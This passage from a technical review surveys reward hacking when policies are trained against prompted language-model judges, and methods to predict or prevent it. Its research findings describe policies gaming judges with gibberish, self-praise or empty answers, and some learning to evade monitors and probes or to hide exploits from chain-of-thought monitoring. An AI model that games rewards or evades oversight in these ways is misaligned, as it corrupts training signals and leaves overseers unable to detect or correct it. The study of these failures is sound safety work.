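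Both factors can be measured with far fewer answers and judgements than a training run needs. Lyu and colleagues took 14 patterns from earlier research, including stray punctuation, gibberish, unsupported claims of correctness and text presented as instructions to the grader. They submitted an example of each as the answer to 471 mathematics problems, about 6,600 judgements in all, and counted how many the judge accepted. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy and counted how often each pattern appeared. By comparison, one of their 300-step training runs took 76,800 answers and as many judgements.

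### Predictions recorded before training

The policy in these experiments was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, and each judge compared its answers with a reference answer. On its own, the policy wrote the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded them about 0.03 times a step.

Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so that the same pattern was common in one version and rare in another. Each judge's false-positive rate stayed the same.

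They recorded every exposure and then trained policies in 36 main runs with seven judges. Three of the runs were controls with no added patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of the policy's output made up of wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points. This happened in 12 runs. The AUROC column below covers the 24 runs with the four main judges.

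| Predictor | First exploited pattern named correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of producing the pattern alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in Haosen Wang's experiments, applied here to exploited and unexploited patterns, so guessing gives 0.5. A judge's accuracy is the same for every pattern, so it can't distinguish one from another. Accuracy's AUROC of 0.379 means that, if anything, policies exploited the more accurate judges more often. One judge scored 97.9% on ordinary answers, and policies exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from scored 93.3%, and policies exploited it in only one of three runs.

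False-positive rates alone separate exploited patterns from unexploited ones nearly as well as exposure does. A developer who only wants to know whether a judge is vulnerable could therefore skip sampling the policy and lose little. But exposure is much better for predicting which pattern the policy will exploit first.

The 12 correct predictions are not fully independent, because those runs started from only three versions of the policy. Lyu and colleagues also trained six policies from separate starting points, adding two patterns to each. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one pattern first, while one of exposure's two factors, used alone, predicted the other. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

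Exposure also gives a rough date. Rearranging the formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the 12 runs, exploitation begins at about step

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

where $x$ is the exposure. For the pattern with an exposure of 2.3, this gives step 119, with a 90% window from about 64 to 223. For the pattern at 0.7 it gives step 411, after a 300-step run would have finished. In the six extra runs, exploitation began inside the predicted windows but always early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so a developer shouldn't treat the central estimate as a safe place to stop.

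In the main runs, which used four judges, the lowest exposure at which a policy exploited any pattern was 1.92. Lyu and colleagues used this value as a threshold to predict whether exploitation would occur in nine runs with three other judges, and they were right about eight of the runs.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

All 12 exploited runs used problems that the untrained policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times, no pattern led to exploitation, even at exposures as high as 9.4. Much of the difference arises because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group.

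Suppose a judge gives rewards of 1 or 0 to a group of eight answers and accepts a share $q$ of them. The mean reward is $q$, and the sample standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. The advantage of an accepted answer is then

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of only 0.54. On a hard problem, an exploit may be the only accepted answer in its group, so a single mistake by the judge changes the policy a lot. For the judges that policies exploited, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

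Rejected exploits count too, because they have negative advantages. On average, the advantage of a bad answer is proportional to

$$\frac{F - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

so training favours a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. Take a pattern with a false-positive rate of 60%. On hard problems, where the judge might accept 21% of answers, the expression comes to about 0.96. On easy problems, where it might accept 64%, it is slightly negative, and training discourages the pattern. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this expression by the policy's rate of producing each pattern, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

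The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. However, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found a similar effect in programming. On problems that the policy initially solved about 20% of the time, all ten unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking. On problems it initially solved 49% of the time, six of ten runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

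### What a list of known patterns misses

These results come from one small policy, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. The patterns were common enough to exploit only because the researchers had added them, and no exploitation occurred in the three control runs. The experiments therefore show which loophole a policy learns to exploit when it already produces several kinds of bad answer, but not how it comes to produce them.

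A sample of 4,000 answers may also be too small for a longer run. A pattern that never appears in the sample could still have an exposure as high as 0.19. Extrapolating the timing formula well beyond the data it was fitted to would place exploitation of such a pattern near step 1,600, which matters for a run of several thousand steps but not for one of 300.

A newer judge may have few of the listed weaknesses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model released in 2026, accepted a lone punctuation mark on 84.7% of problems but almost none of the other patterns. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 1.5% of problems. A low acceptance rate is reassuring only about the patterns tested.

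It gives no protection against ordinary wrong solutions, because Lyu and colleagues' definitions exclude any answer that contains real mathematical work. The best judge in Haosen Wang's experiments on grade-school mathematics initially accepted 16% of one policy's wrong solutions. If two-thirds of that policy's answers were wrong, the judge would reward about 27 wrong answers per 256, far above the threshold of 1.92. A developer who has some correct answers can measure this total. But wrong solutions don't follow a single pattern, and the total doesn't show which kind of mistake training will make more common.

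### Judges with a known bias

Open-ended tasks are harder to audit because no answer key shows which high-scoring answers are undeserved. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by deliberately adding a bias to the judge. In the paper's environment, CHERRL, one copy of the general model Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against a rubric. A second copy checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the score if it finds that feature. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the rubric score separately.

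The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions, and tested four biases on each task. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. They dated the onset of exploitation to the step when the gap between the two scores and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers had both passed set thresholds.

The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. The last column gives the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same task.

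| Task | Feature earning the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Reassuring closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
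| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Within each task, exploitation began earlier when the feature had a higher odds ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, so the feature becomes common before the policy depends on the bonus. If so, the biases that policies exploit first may be the hardest to recognise, because they initially accompany real improvement.

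Six runs are too few to establish this, and the researchers don't compare the odds ratio with how often the policy wrote each feature at the start. They do suspect that two runs showed no exploitation because the features were rare, which fits Lyu and colleagues' account. A developer would also need reliable quality ratings to calculate the ratio, though a modest sample rated by people might be enough.

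Comparing a trained policy with the untrained model can miss the damage from exploitation. The untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark. All three policies that exploited the judge on the instruction task ended below their starting score, but two of the three on the health task ended slightly above theirs. A developer making this comparison would see that these two had improved, but not that training with an unbiased judge would have produced a better policy.

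Arena-Hard scores did not reveal even the worst result on instructions. The policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model grading the benchmark gave higher scores for some of the same habits.

### Finding the onset in training logs

Once exploitation starts, it can spread quickly. In the health run that rewarded particular words, the share of top-scoring answers containing them rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The fixed layout spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the layout, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly only 66% of the time when asked directly.

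The detection agent is a language model that uses tools to read and analyse training logs and find the step at which exploitation began. It sees each answer with its prompt, training step, total score and rubric, but not the separate rubric score or the bonus. In successful cases, the agent compares answers from early and late in training, forms a hypothesis about what changed, measures how common that feature is at intermediate steps, and narrows down when it began to rise sharply.

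The better of the monitor's two versions misjudged the onset of exploitation by an average of 20 steps across the six exploited runs, or 120 steps in total. The fixed-layout run accounted for 82 of those steps. Exploitation developed so gradually in that run that the researchers gave a range for its onset, from step 301 to step 443. Errors in the other five runs were between 4 and 16 steps. General coding agents given the same logs had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which looked at a few answers from each of 16 steps without comparing steps, raised no alert in three of the six runs.

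The agent used about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost roughly five cents, so price is no obstacle to using one. Its reliability is harder to judge. The researchers tested it only on runs with exploitation, not on the two without any, so the results give no false-alarm rate. It also read the logs after training had finished, when it could compare early answers with late ones full of the exploit. An agent monitoring a live run would have to recognise the change from its first signs. The added biases also mostly left visible traces in wording or layout, which ordinary wrong solutions may not do.

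### When a monitor affects the reward

A team that can detect exploitation during training can act on it, for example by reducing the reward of any answer that looks like an exploit. Wong and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on three tasks where the policy had learned to hack without special prompting. In programming, the policy could replace the function meant to test its code. In medical chat, it received partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. When writing biographies, it could gain more reward for detail than it lost by inventing facts.

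Before training against several general models, the researchers measured how well those models detected these exploits. The models' instructions described the evaluation and reward hacking in general terms, without revealing the loophole.

| Task | Monitor | Exploits detected | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 4.7% |
| Programming | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.2% | 11.1% |
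| Programming | Qwen3-235B | 67.3% | 3.5% |
| Programming | GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| Medical chat | Qwen3-235B | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| Biographies | Qwen3-235B | 29.4% | 25.4% |

These monitors found most exploits in code but few in medical advice. On biographies, Qwen3-235B flagged honest answers almost as often as exploits, though there were only 93 test cases. Medical advice and biographies are closer than code to the open-ended work for which developers need a judge.

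Wong and colleagues then used the Qwen3-235B monitor to penalise flagged answers on the programming task. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. A correct solution earned 3 points, code that ran earned 0.5, and a flagged answer lost 3. At the stage when hacking usually broke out, the policy solved about 35% of problems. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are

$$\text{exploit: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

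so honest attempts pay better. With Qwen3-235B's measured rates, the same calculation gives 1.48 for an exploit and 1.45 for an honest attempt. So even before the policy had learned to avoid detection, exploits still paid slightly better than honest attempts.

The policy learned to evade the monitor. Explanations placed after the code appeared in 5% of exploits in unmonitored runs and 29% in monitored runs. Labelled printouts of test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features were associated with more mistakes by the monitor, but only very weakly, so other changes must account for most of the decline in its performance.

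In the first three runs, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other models, which had played no part in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. This is further evidence that judges share blind spots.

A monitor's detection rate before training was also a poor guide to how well it would work. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B had almost equal detection rates before training, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3-235B. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. One that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as the real monitors, because its mistakes followed no pattern that a policy could learn.

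The researchers also tested a probe, a small classifier that monitors the policy's internal activations. When they penalised flagged answers, policies first exploited the probe's existing errors and later changed their own activations so that it stopped responding. When they left flagged answers out of the update instead, policies did not change their activations like this but still found exploits that the probe missed. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also gave the policy more reason to evade the monitor.

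On the other two tasks, monitoring worked much better with a lower threshold for flagging answers, easier training problems and a more capable judge as the monitor. Compared with no monitoring, this setup reduced reward hacking by 23 percentage points in medical chat and 86 in biographies. The best version with a probe reduced it by only 9 points in biographies. Wong and colleagues tuned these monitors on tasks where they already knew the loophole and could count exploits exactly, so a team facing an unknown exploit would have less information for tuning its monitor.

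### Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

Wong and colleagues' policy answered without reasoning first, but many current models write a chain of thought before the answer. A policy may describe an exploit there that its answer conceals. Monitoring the chain of thought is one of the more useful ways to notice exploitation, but it works only while training does not reward the policy for making its reasoning look good. If the grader that sets the reward also reads the chain of thought, training may favour reasoning that satisfies the grader. The policy could then keep using the exploit but stop writing about it.

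OpenAI found that it had accidentally let language-model graders read the models' reasoning during some reinforcement learning of recent models. It investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor, and presented evidence that it had not. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

A developer using a prompted judge could easily make the same error, since the simplest way to grade a rollout is to send the judge everything the policy wrote. Removing the reasoning first takes little effort, but the judge may then miss an exploit that the reasoning would have revealed, so a separate monitor with no influence on the reward has to read the reasoning instead. Even this may not fully protect the reasoning, since Wong and colleagues cite research in which grading only the final output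 also made the chain of thought less informative.

### After the first loophole

Blocking the first exploit delays exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of their runs with an added rule that rejected the pattern the policy had originally exploited. The policy began to exploit a different pattern only 10 steps later than it had exploited the original one in one run, and 20 steps later in the other. They repeated two other runs with a rule against the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy's first exploit did not change. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in none.

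A policy can also switch from one exploit to another by itself. One of the runs with two added patterns started with an exposure of 3.37 for an appeal to authority, which the judge accepted 61% of the time, and 0.89 for an empty claim of proof, which it accepted 90% of the time. The policy began to exploit the appeal to authority at step 50, as exposure predicted. The timing formula predicts that it would begin to exploit the claim of proof at about step 317, but it did so at step 70, and by the end of the run the claim of proof had replaced the appeal to authority.

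The first exploit changes what counts as an above-average answer. When nearly every answer in a group appeals to authority, the judge accepts about 61% of the group, so that pattern no longer has an advantage. The claim of proof then has a calculated average advantage of about 0.59. Any pattern that the judge accepts more often than the appeal to authority can now spread if the policy still writes it occasionally. In another run with the same two patterns, the policy had already stopped claiming proof, and the appeal to authority remained.

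A team that runs an audit before training can therefore predict which known loophole the policy will probably exploit first, and roughly when. It can't predict later exploits from the same measurements, because the first exploit changes how often the policy writes each pattern and how often the judge accepts its answers overall. The team could measure exposure again at later checkpoints, though Lyu and colleagues did not test this, and the new audit would still cover only the patterns on its list.

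## Whether exploitation can be prevented without restoring the complexity

Blocking loopholes one at a time only delays exploitation, so preventing it requires a method that works throughout training. Researchers have tried restraining the policy, adding more judges, revising the judge during training, and training an opponent to point out the policy's mistakes. All of these restore some of the complexity that developers hoped to avoid by prompting a judge, and those later in the list generally restore more.

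### Stopping early

Early stopping doesn't complicate the training run, but choosing the checkpoint requires a measure of quality that the policy hasn't learned to exploit. Early stopping also can't produce a policy better than the run's best checkpoint. In the mathematics runs by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, even the best checkpoint was 4.7 points behind a policy trained on the correct answers.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues report a possible warning sign of reward hacking that can be checked without knowing the correct answers. When a small policy in one of their runs began to hack a prompted judge, the norm of its gradient rose, meaning that a small change to the policy's weights could raise the reward faster. They caution that the norm could mislead if a judge makes the same mistake over a wide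 range of answers, because the reward would then have no steep slopes to detect.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty requires running a frozen copy of the starting model on every rollout, but it needs no labels or second judge. The evidence on whether it prevents exploitation is mixed. In experiments with learned reward models, Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting model, penalised policies reached no higher gold reward than unpenalised ones. Yixin Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights against their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy hacked the judge at every weight.

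Ackermann and colleagues, however, report that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They trained two Qwen2.5 policies against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model prompted to score each answer from 1 to 5. They gave the judge the correct answer. The table shows the policies' accuracy on new problems.

| Source of reward and restraint | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
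|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Prompted judge, no restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Prompted judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Prompted judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based check, no restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% |

The penalty greatly helped the larger policy, which otherwise lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, but this comparison appears to rest on one run with the penalty and one without. For the smaller policy, Ackermann and colleagues averaged three runs, and the penalty's 3.5-point advantage is smaller than the 3.8-point standard deviation of the runs without it.

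Some of the conflict arises because Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from the initial policy, while Ackermann and colleagues compared them at the end of training. A penalty that only slows the policy down would look useless in the first comparison but valuable in the second, because the slower policy would not yet have reached the worst of the decline.

The KL penalty may do more than slow the policy down. In a separate test on general requests, Ackermann and colleagues trained policies against learned reward models and used win rates measured during training to stop every run early. A policy with 3 billion parameters beat the reference answers 52.8% of the time with a KL penalty and 44.2% without one. Two smaller policies gained 4 and 6 percentage points. These gains may be somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the penalty weight at each size, which gave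 the penalised policies more chances to do well. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preference labels and graded the results.

The type of exploit probably matters as well. Suppose the starting model writes some exploitable pattern in a share $p$ of its answers, and training makes the policy write it every time without changing anything else. The KL divergence is then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log \frac{1}{p}$$

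If a policy learns to always use a pattern that appears in one of every 1,000 of the original model's answers, its KL divergence from that model can be as low as 6.9. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the highest that Yixin Liu and colleagues tried, the policy would lose 0.69 points of reward. Their judges scored answers from 0 to 9, so if those scores were the reward, a pattern that raised the score by one point would still increase the total reward. The near-gibberish summaries that Stiennon and colleagues produced had a KL divergence of 250. At the same weight, they would lose 25 points, which even the maximum score of 9 could not offset.

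The exploits on GSM8K were closer to gibberish, with excessive brackets and new HTML tags that the starting model would seldom produce. A KL penalty can outweigh the reward for such text, but it has much less effect on the kind of fluent answer that the starting model already writes occasionally. This is only a likely explanation, because the studies also differ in their judges, tasks and policies.

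### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation penalises the policy for depending on steep changes in reward and lets it move as far from the starting model as it likes. If $J(\phi)$ is the average reward of a policy with weights $\phi$, training maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning behind it is that a scorer must be wrong somewhere if two nearly identical answers have the same true quality but very different scores. Adding a stray HTML tag, for instance, should not turn a 1 into a 5. A policy that relies on such a tag is on a narrow peak, where a small change to its weights would lose the reward. The penalty favours broader peaks, where similar answers get similar scores.

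The software applies the penalty by calculating the gradient at the current weights and again a small step away, then using the difference to correct the update. It reuses the same rollouts, so it needs no extra answers or judge calls. In one set of mathematics runs, the penalty raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so each step took about 1% longer. The software also doesn't need to keep a reference model in memory.

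On GSM8K, the smaller policy achieved 77% of the improvement it made with a rule-based check, and the larger policy achieved 86%. In the test on general requests, gradient regularisation raised the 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested a simpler change that keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. This tends to reduce the gradient norm indirectly. On summarisation with learned reward models, the change raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but a different policy with 1.5 billion parameters did not improve.

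The theory covers only errors that appear as sharp peaks. A judge that overrates all long, heavily formatted answers makes a broad error, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could steer a policy towards such an error. They did not see this happen, but their judge had the correct answers and their policies were small, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for essays or advice, where style may affect the judge more.

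### Several judges

If one judge has a blind spot, averaging its score with those of other judges may keep the policy from exploiting it. Researchers first tried this with learned reward models, and in 2023 Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of them reduced over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found the same. It also found that ensembles worked better if their models already differed before fine-tuning on preferences, but that all the models still shared some errors, which a policy could exploit.

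Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors reduce the benefit. Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The error in the average score of $J$ judges then has variance

$$\sigma^2 \left( \frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho \right)$$

The first term shrinks as the panel grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. The panel is worth the same as

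$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab found that four of the scoring models they tested were worth about 1.5. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

Panels of prompted models have a similar problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Guneet Kohli found that nine language models were worth 2.18 independent judges on a classification task. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

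Selecting high-scoring answers makes shared errors more important, because those are the errors that survive averaging. Afrin and Shihab prove that if a program picks the highest-scoring of $K$ answers, and the error in the average score has variance $v$ and no unusually heavy tails, the score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v \log K}$$

on average, leaving aside errors that are the same for every answer to a prompt. With 32 answers and $\sigma = 1$, this limit is 2.6 for one judge and 1.3 for four independent judges. For four judges worth 1.5, it is 2.1, so the panel provides less than half the protection that its size suggests.

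Developers sometimes lower an ensemble's reward when its judges disagree. This helps with errors that only some judges make, but if every judge overrates an answer by two points, the error causes no disagreement. The scores are the same as if the answer were two points better. Afrin and Shihab therefore conclude that judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, and that detecting one requires outside evidence about quality.

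In one of their tests, five scoring models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems, but the answer with the highest average score was correct for only 12. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or penalising disagreement, were not clearly better than a plain average. The setting was unusually hard, because the model that wrote the answers could solve only 3% of the problems. The test also involved no training. Zhou's policy, which trained against three judges together, learned to fool all of them.

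Adding judges doesn't require a preference dataset. However, a 300-step run that needs 76,800 calls with one judge needs 384,000 with five, and each judge may need its own hardware. Afrin and Shihab point out that a score of 7 may mean different things to different judges, so developers may need labelled answers to put the scores on a common scale.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions during training

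Developers can also keep one judge and change its criteria. The usual reason, given in *EvoRS* (2026), is that criteria fixed in advance can miss kinds of answers that the policy starts to write only during training.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, automate such changes with a method called Meta Policy Optimization (MPO). At regular intervals, a second prompted model reads a sample of tasks, the policy's answers, the judge's scores and the current rubric. It then revises the rubric in three steps:

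1. It checks whether the scores were accurate and whether the policy is exploiting a loophole.
2. It adds or rewrites criteria, with descriptions and examples, and adjusts the scoring scale.
3. It merges the revisions suggested by the different samples into one rubric, which the judge uses until the next revision.

In the main test, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to write essays, using Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters as judges. A 72-billion-parameter model revised the rubric every ten batches, or 40 times in the run. GPT-4o then compared essays from the trained policies, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are comparable within each column of the table.

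| Judge's instructions | 32B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 794 | 889 |
| Basic prompt, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Prompt refined automatically, fixed | 970 | 1050 |
| Expert's prompt, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
| Basic prompt, revised during training | 1168 | 1244 |

On the usual Elo scale, the policy trained with the revised prompt and the 72B judge would beat the one trained with the fixed basic prompt about 68% of the time. With the expert's prompt and the same judge, the policy learned to submit a title and no essay, and often received 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repeats also failed, but they used the same random seed, so they don't show how common the failure is.

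Policies trained with MPO also sometimes submitted only a title or wrote in Chinese. The second model detected this and revised the rubric, and training recovered, so exploitation still occurred but didn't last. These failures are probably easier to detect than ordinary mistakes, which the second model may miss for the same reasons as the judge.

Kim and colleagues also compared MPO with a prompt that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs, fixing exploits as they appeared. MPO policies rated 61 points higher with the larger judge and 145 points higher with the smaller one. If these results hold on other tasks, automatic revision could save a lot of work.

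The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On summarising legislation, the policy trained with a fixed prompt that GPT-4o had helped write earned a higher Elo rating than the one trained with MPO (1149 versus 1079). Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o, which judged that test, favoured policies trained on its own criteria, and MPO did better on ROUGE, which measures word overlap. In mathematics, MPO solved 50.4% of problems and the better fixed prompt solved 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. All the policies had only 1.5 billion parameters.

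MPO needs no labels and no scorer training, but it makes the reward harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues found that later rubrics were stricter and gave the same essays lower scores. The scale also expanded, so the raw reward could rise without any improvement in the essays. A developer can still read the rubric, but after a model has rewritten it 40 times, someone has to check that it still describes what the developer wants.

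Other methods train part of this process. In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, a rubric generator writes criteria for each question and a small frozen judge applies them. The generator earns a reward when its criteria lead the judge to rank a pair of the policy's answers correctly. This allows a judge with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, but the generator is a second model to train. *RubricEM* (2026) describes a judge whose store of rubrics changes as the policy's answers reveal new kinds of failure. The policy also learns to write advice for its own later attempts, which adds a training objective.

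### Adding penalties or retraining the scorer

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, put a prompted judge to a narrower use. They keep a learned reward model as the main source of reward and have the judge look for particular bad habits. Their method, Dynalize, gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the reward

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

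where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds habit $j$ in the answer and 0 otherwise. Every five steps, a large general model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 rollouts and looks for undesirable habits among the answers that the reward model favours. It can add one penalty at a time, and the software removes a penalty when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it. A smaller general model checks every rollout against the whole list in one pass.

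Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. They measured quality on a separate benchmark for each task.

| Reward | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, last step | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
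| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Policies trained with penalties peaked higher and declined less afterwards, though they still declined somewhat on both tasks. Their last checkpoints were better than the best ones trained on the reward model alone, so early stopping could not have matched the improvement.

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize can't stop a pattern before it appears, so replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as fast under it until the list included a penalty for them. GLM 5.2 also graded the counselling benchmark, so the policy may have gained partly by avoiding things that this one model scores low. Scores improved most on the part of the benchmark that marks down repeated phrases and formulaic replies, but they also rose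 for clinical accuracy and ethical conduct.

Baldo and colleagues used Dynalize to list their reward model's weaknesses, with examples, and then tried to repair the model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, each matching a good reply with one that showed a listed habit, and retrained the reward model. A new policy then hacked the repaired model, mostly in new ways. The two reward models' accuracy on test pairs was 78.5% and 78.6%, so this measure did not reveal the repair or the new exploits.

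This result weakens the case for fixing a scorer once and leaving it alone. It also adds to the doubts about Master-RM-7B, the judge that Zhao and colleagues retrained to reject empty answers.

Retraining the scorer throughout the run may work better. In *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a reward model scores the evidence that a policy extracts from long documents. While the policy trains, the researchers fine-tune the reward model again on examples where its scores are consistent with the final outcome. Moonshot also kept updating its trained judge while training Kimi K2. Both approaches bring back the training runs that a prompted judge was supposed to remove, and the first also depends on outcomes that a program can check.

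### Training an opponent

Debate adds a second player to help the judge. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and Kenton tested, a generator writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a critic reads it and argues that it is wrong. A fixed judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share $r$ of votes that go to it, and the critic's is $1-r$. One policy plays both roles with different prompts, so improving the policy can also improve the critic. After training, developers keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic.

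The baseline was the run described earlier, with the same policy and judge but no critic, in which accuracy peaked and then fell. Debate had a slightly higher peak, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and accuracy then stayed roughly level. Measured against the 77.3% reached by training on correct answers, the share of the gap that debate closed was

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider the stability more important than the extra two points, and it is also more useful to a developer who has no correct answers to check against. If quality stays level after the peak, stopping at the wrong time does little damage. The judge's verdicts also remained about as closely related to correctness as at the start, whereas in the baseline the relationship steadily weakened.

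The critic learned to hack the judge too. In early runs with no limit on its visible output, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. They had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words and take away reward for going over. Even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Against a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. The word limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error that needs more than 150 words.

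Instructions had little effect on the critic's behaviour. In some runs, Brown-Cohen and Kenton told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious errors. It still ended up raising the same petty objections as a critic told to attack every solution, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

Developers need to train the critic rather than prompt an existing model to do the job. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton tried fixed critics in preliminary runs, the results were no better than the baseline. Adding a third turn, in which the generator answered the critic, made no difference with the standard judge but helped with a weakened one. With the third turn, the policy trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge in a two-turn debate.

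Debate uses no labels, but it makes training slower and more complicated. Only about half of each batch trains the generator's solutions, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value to keep training stable. The two roles may also interfere with each other when one model plays both, and using separate models would double the memory. All the tests were in competition mathematics, where a critic can point to a specific false step. On questions of taste or judgement, the judge may have much more trouble telling a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive.

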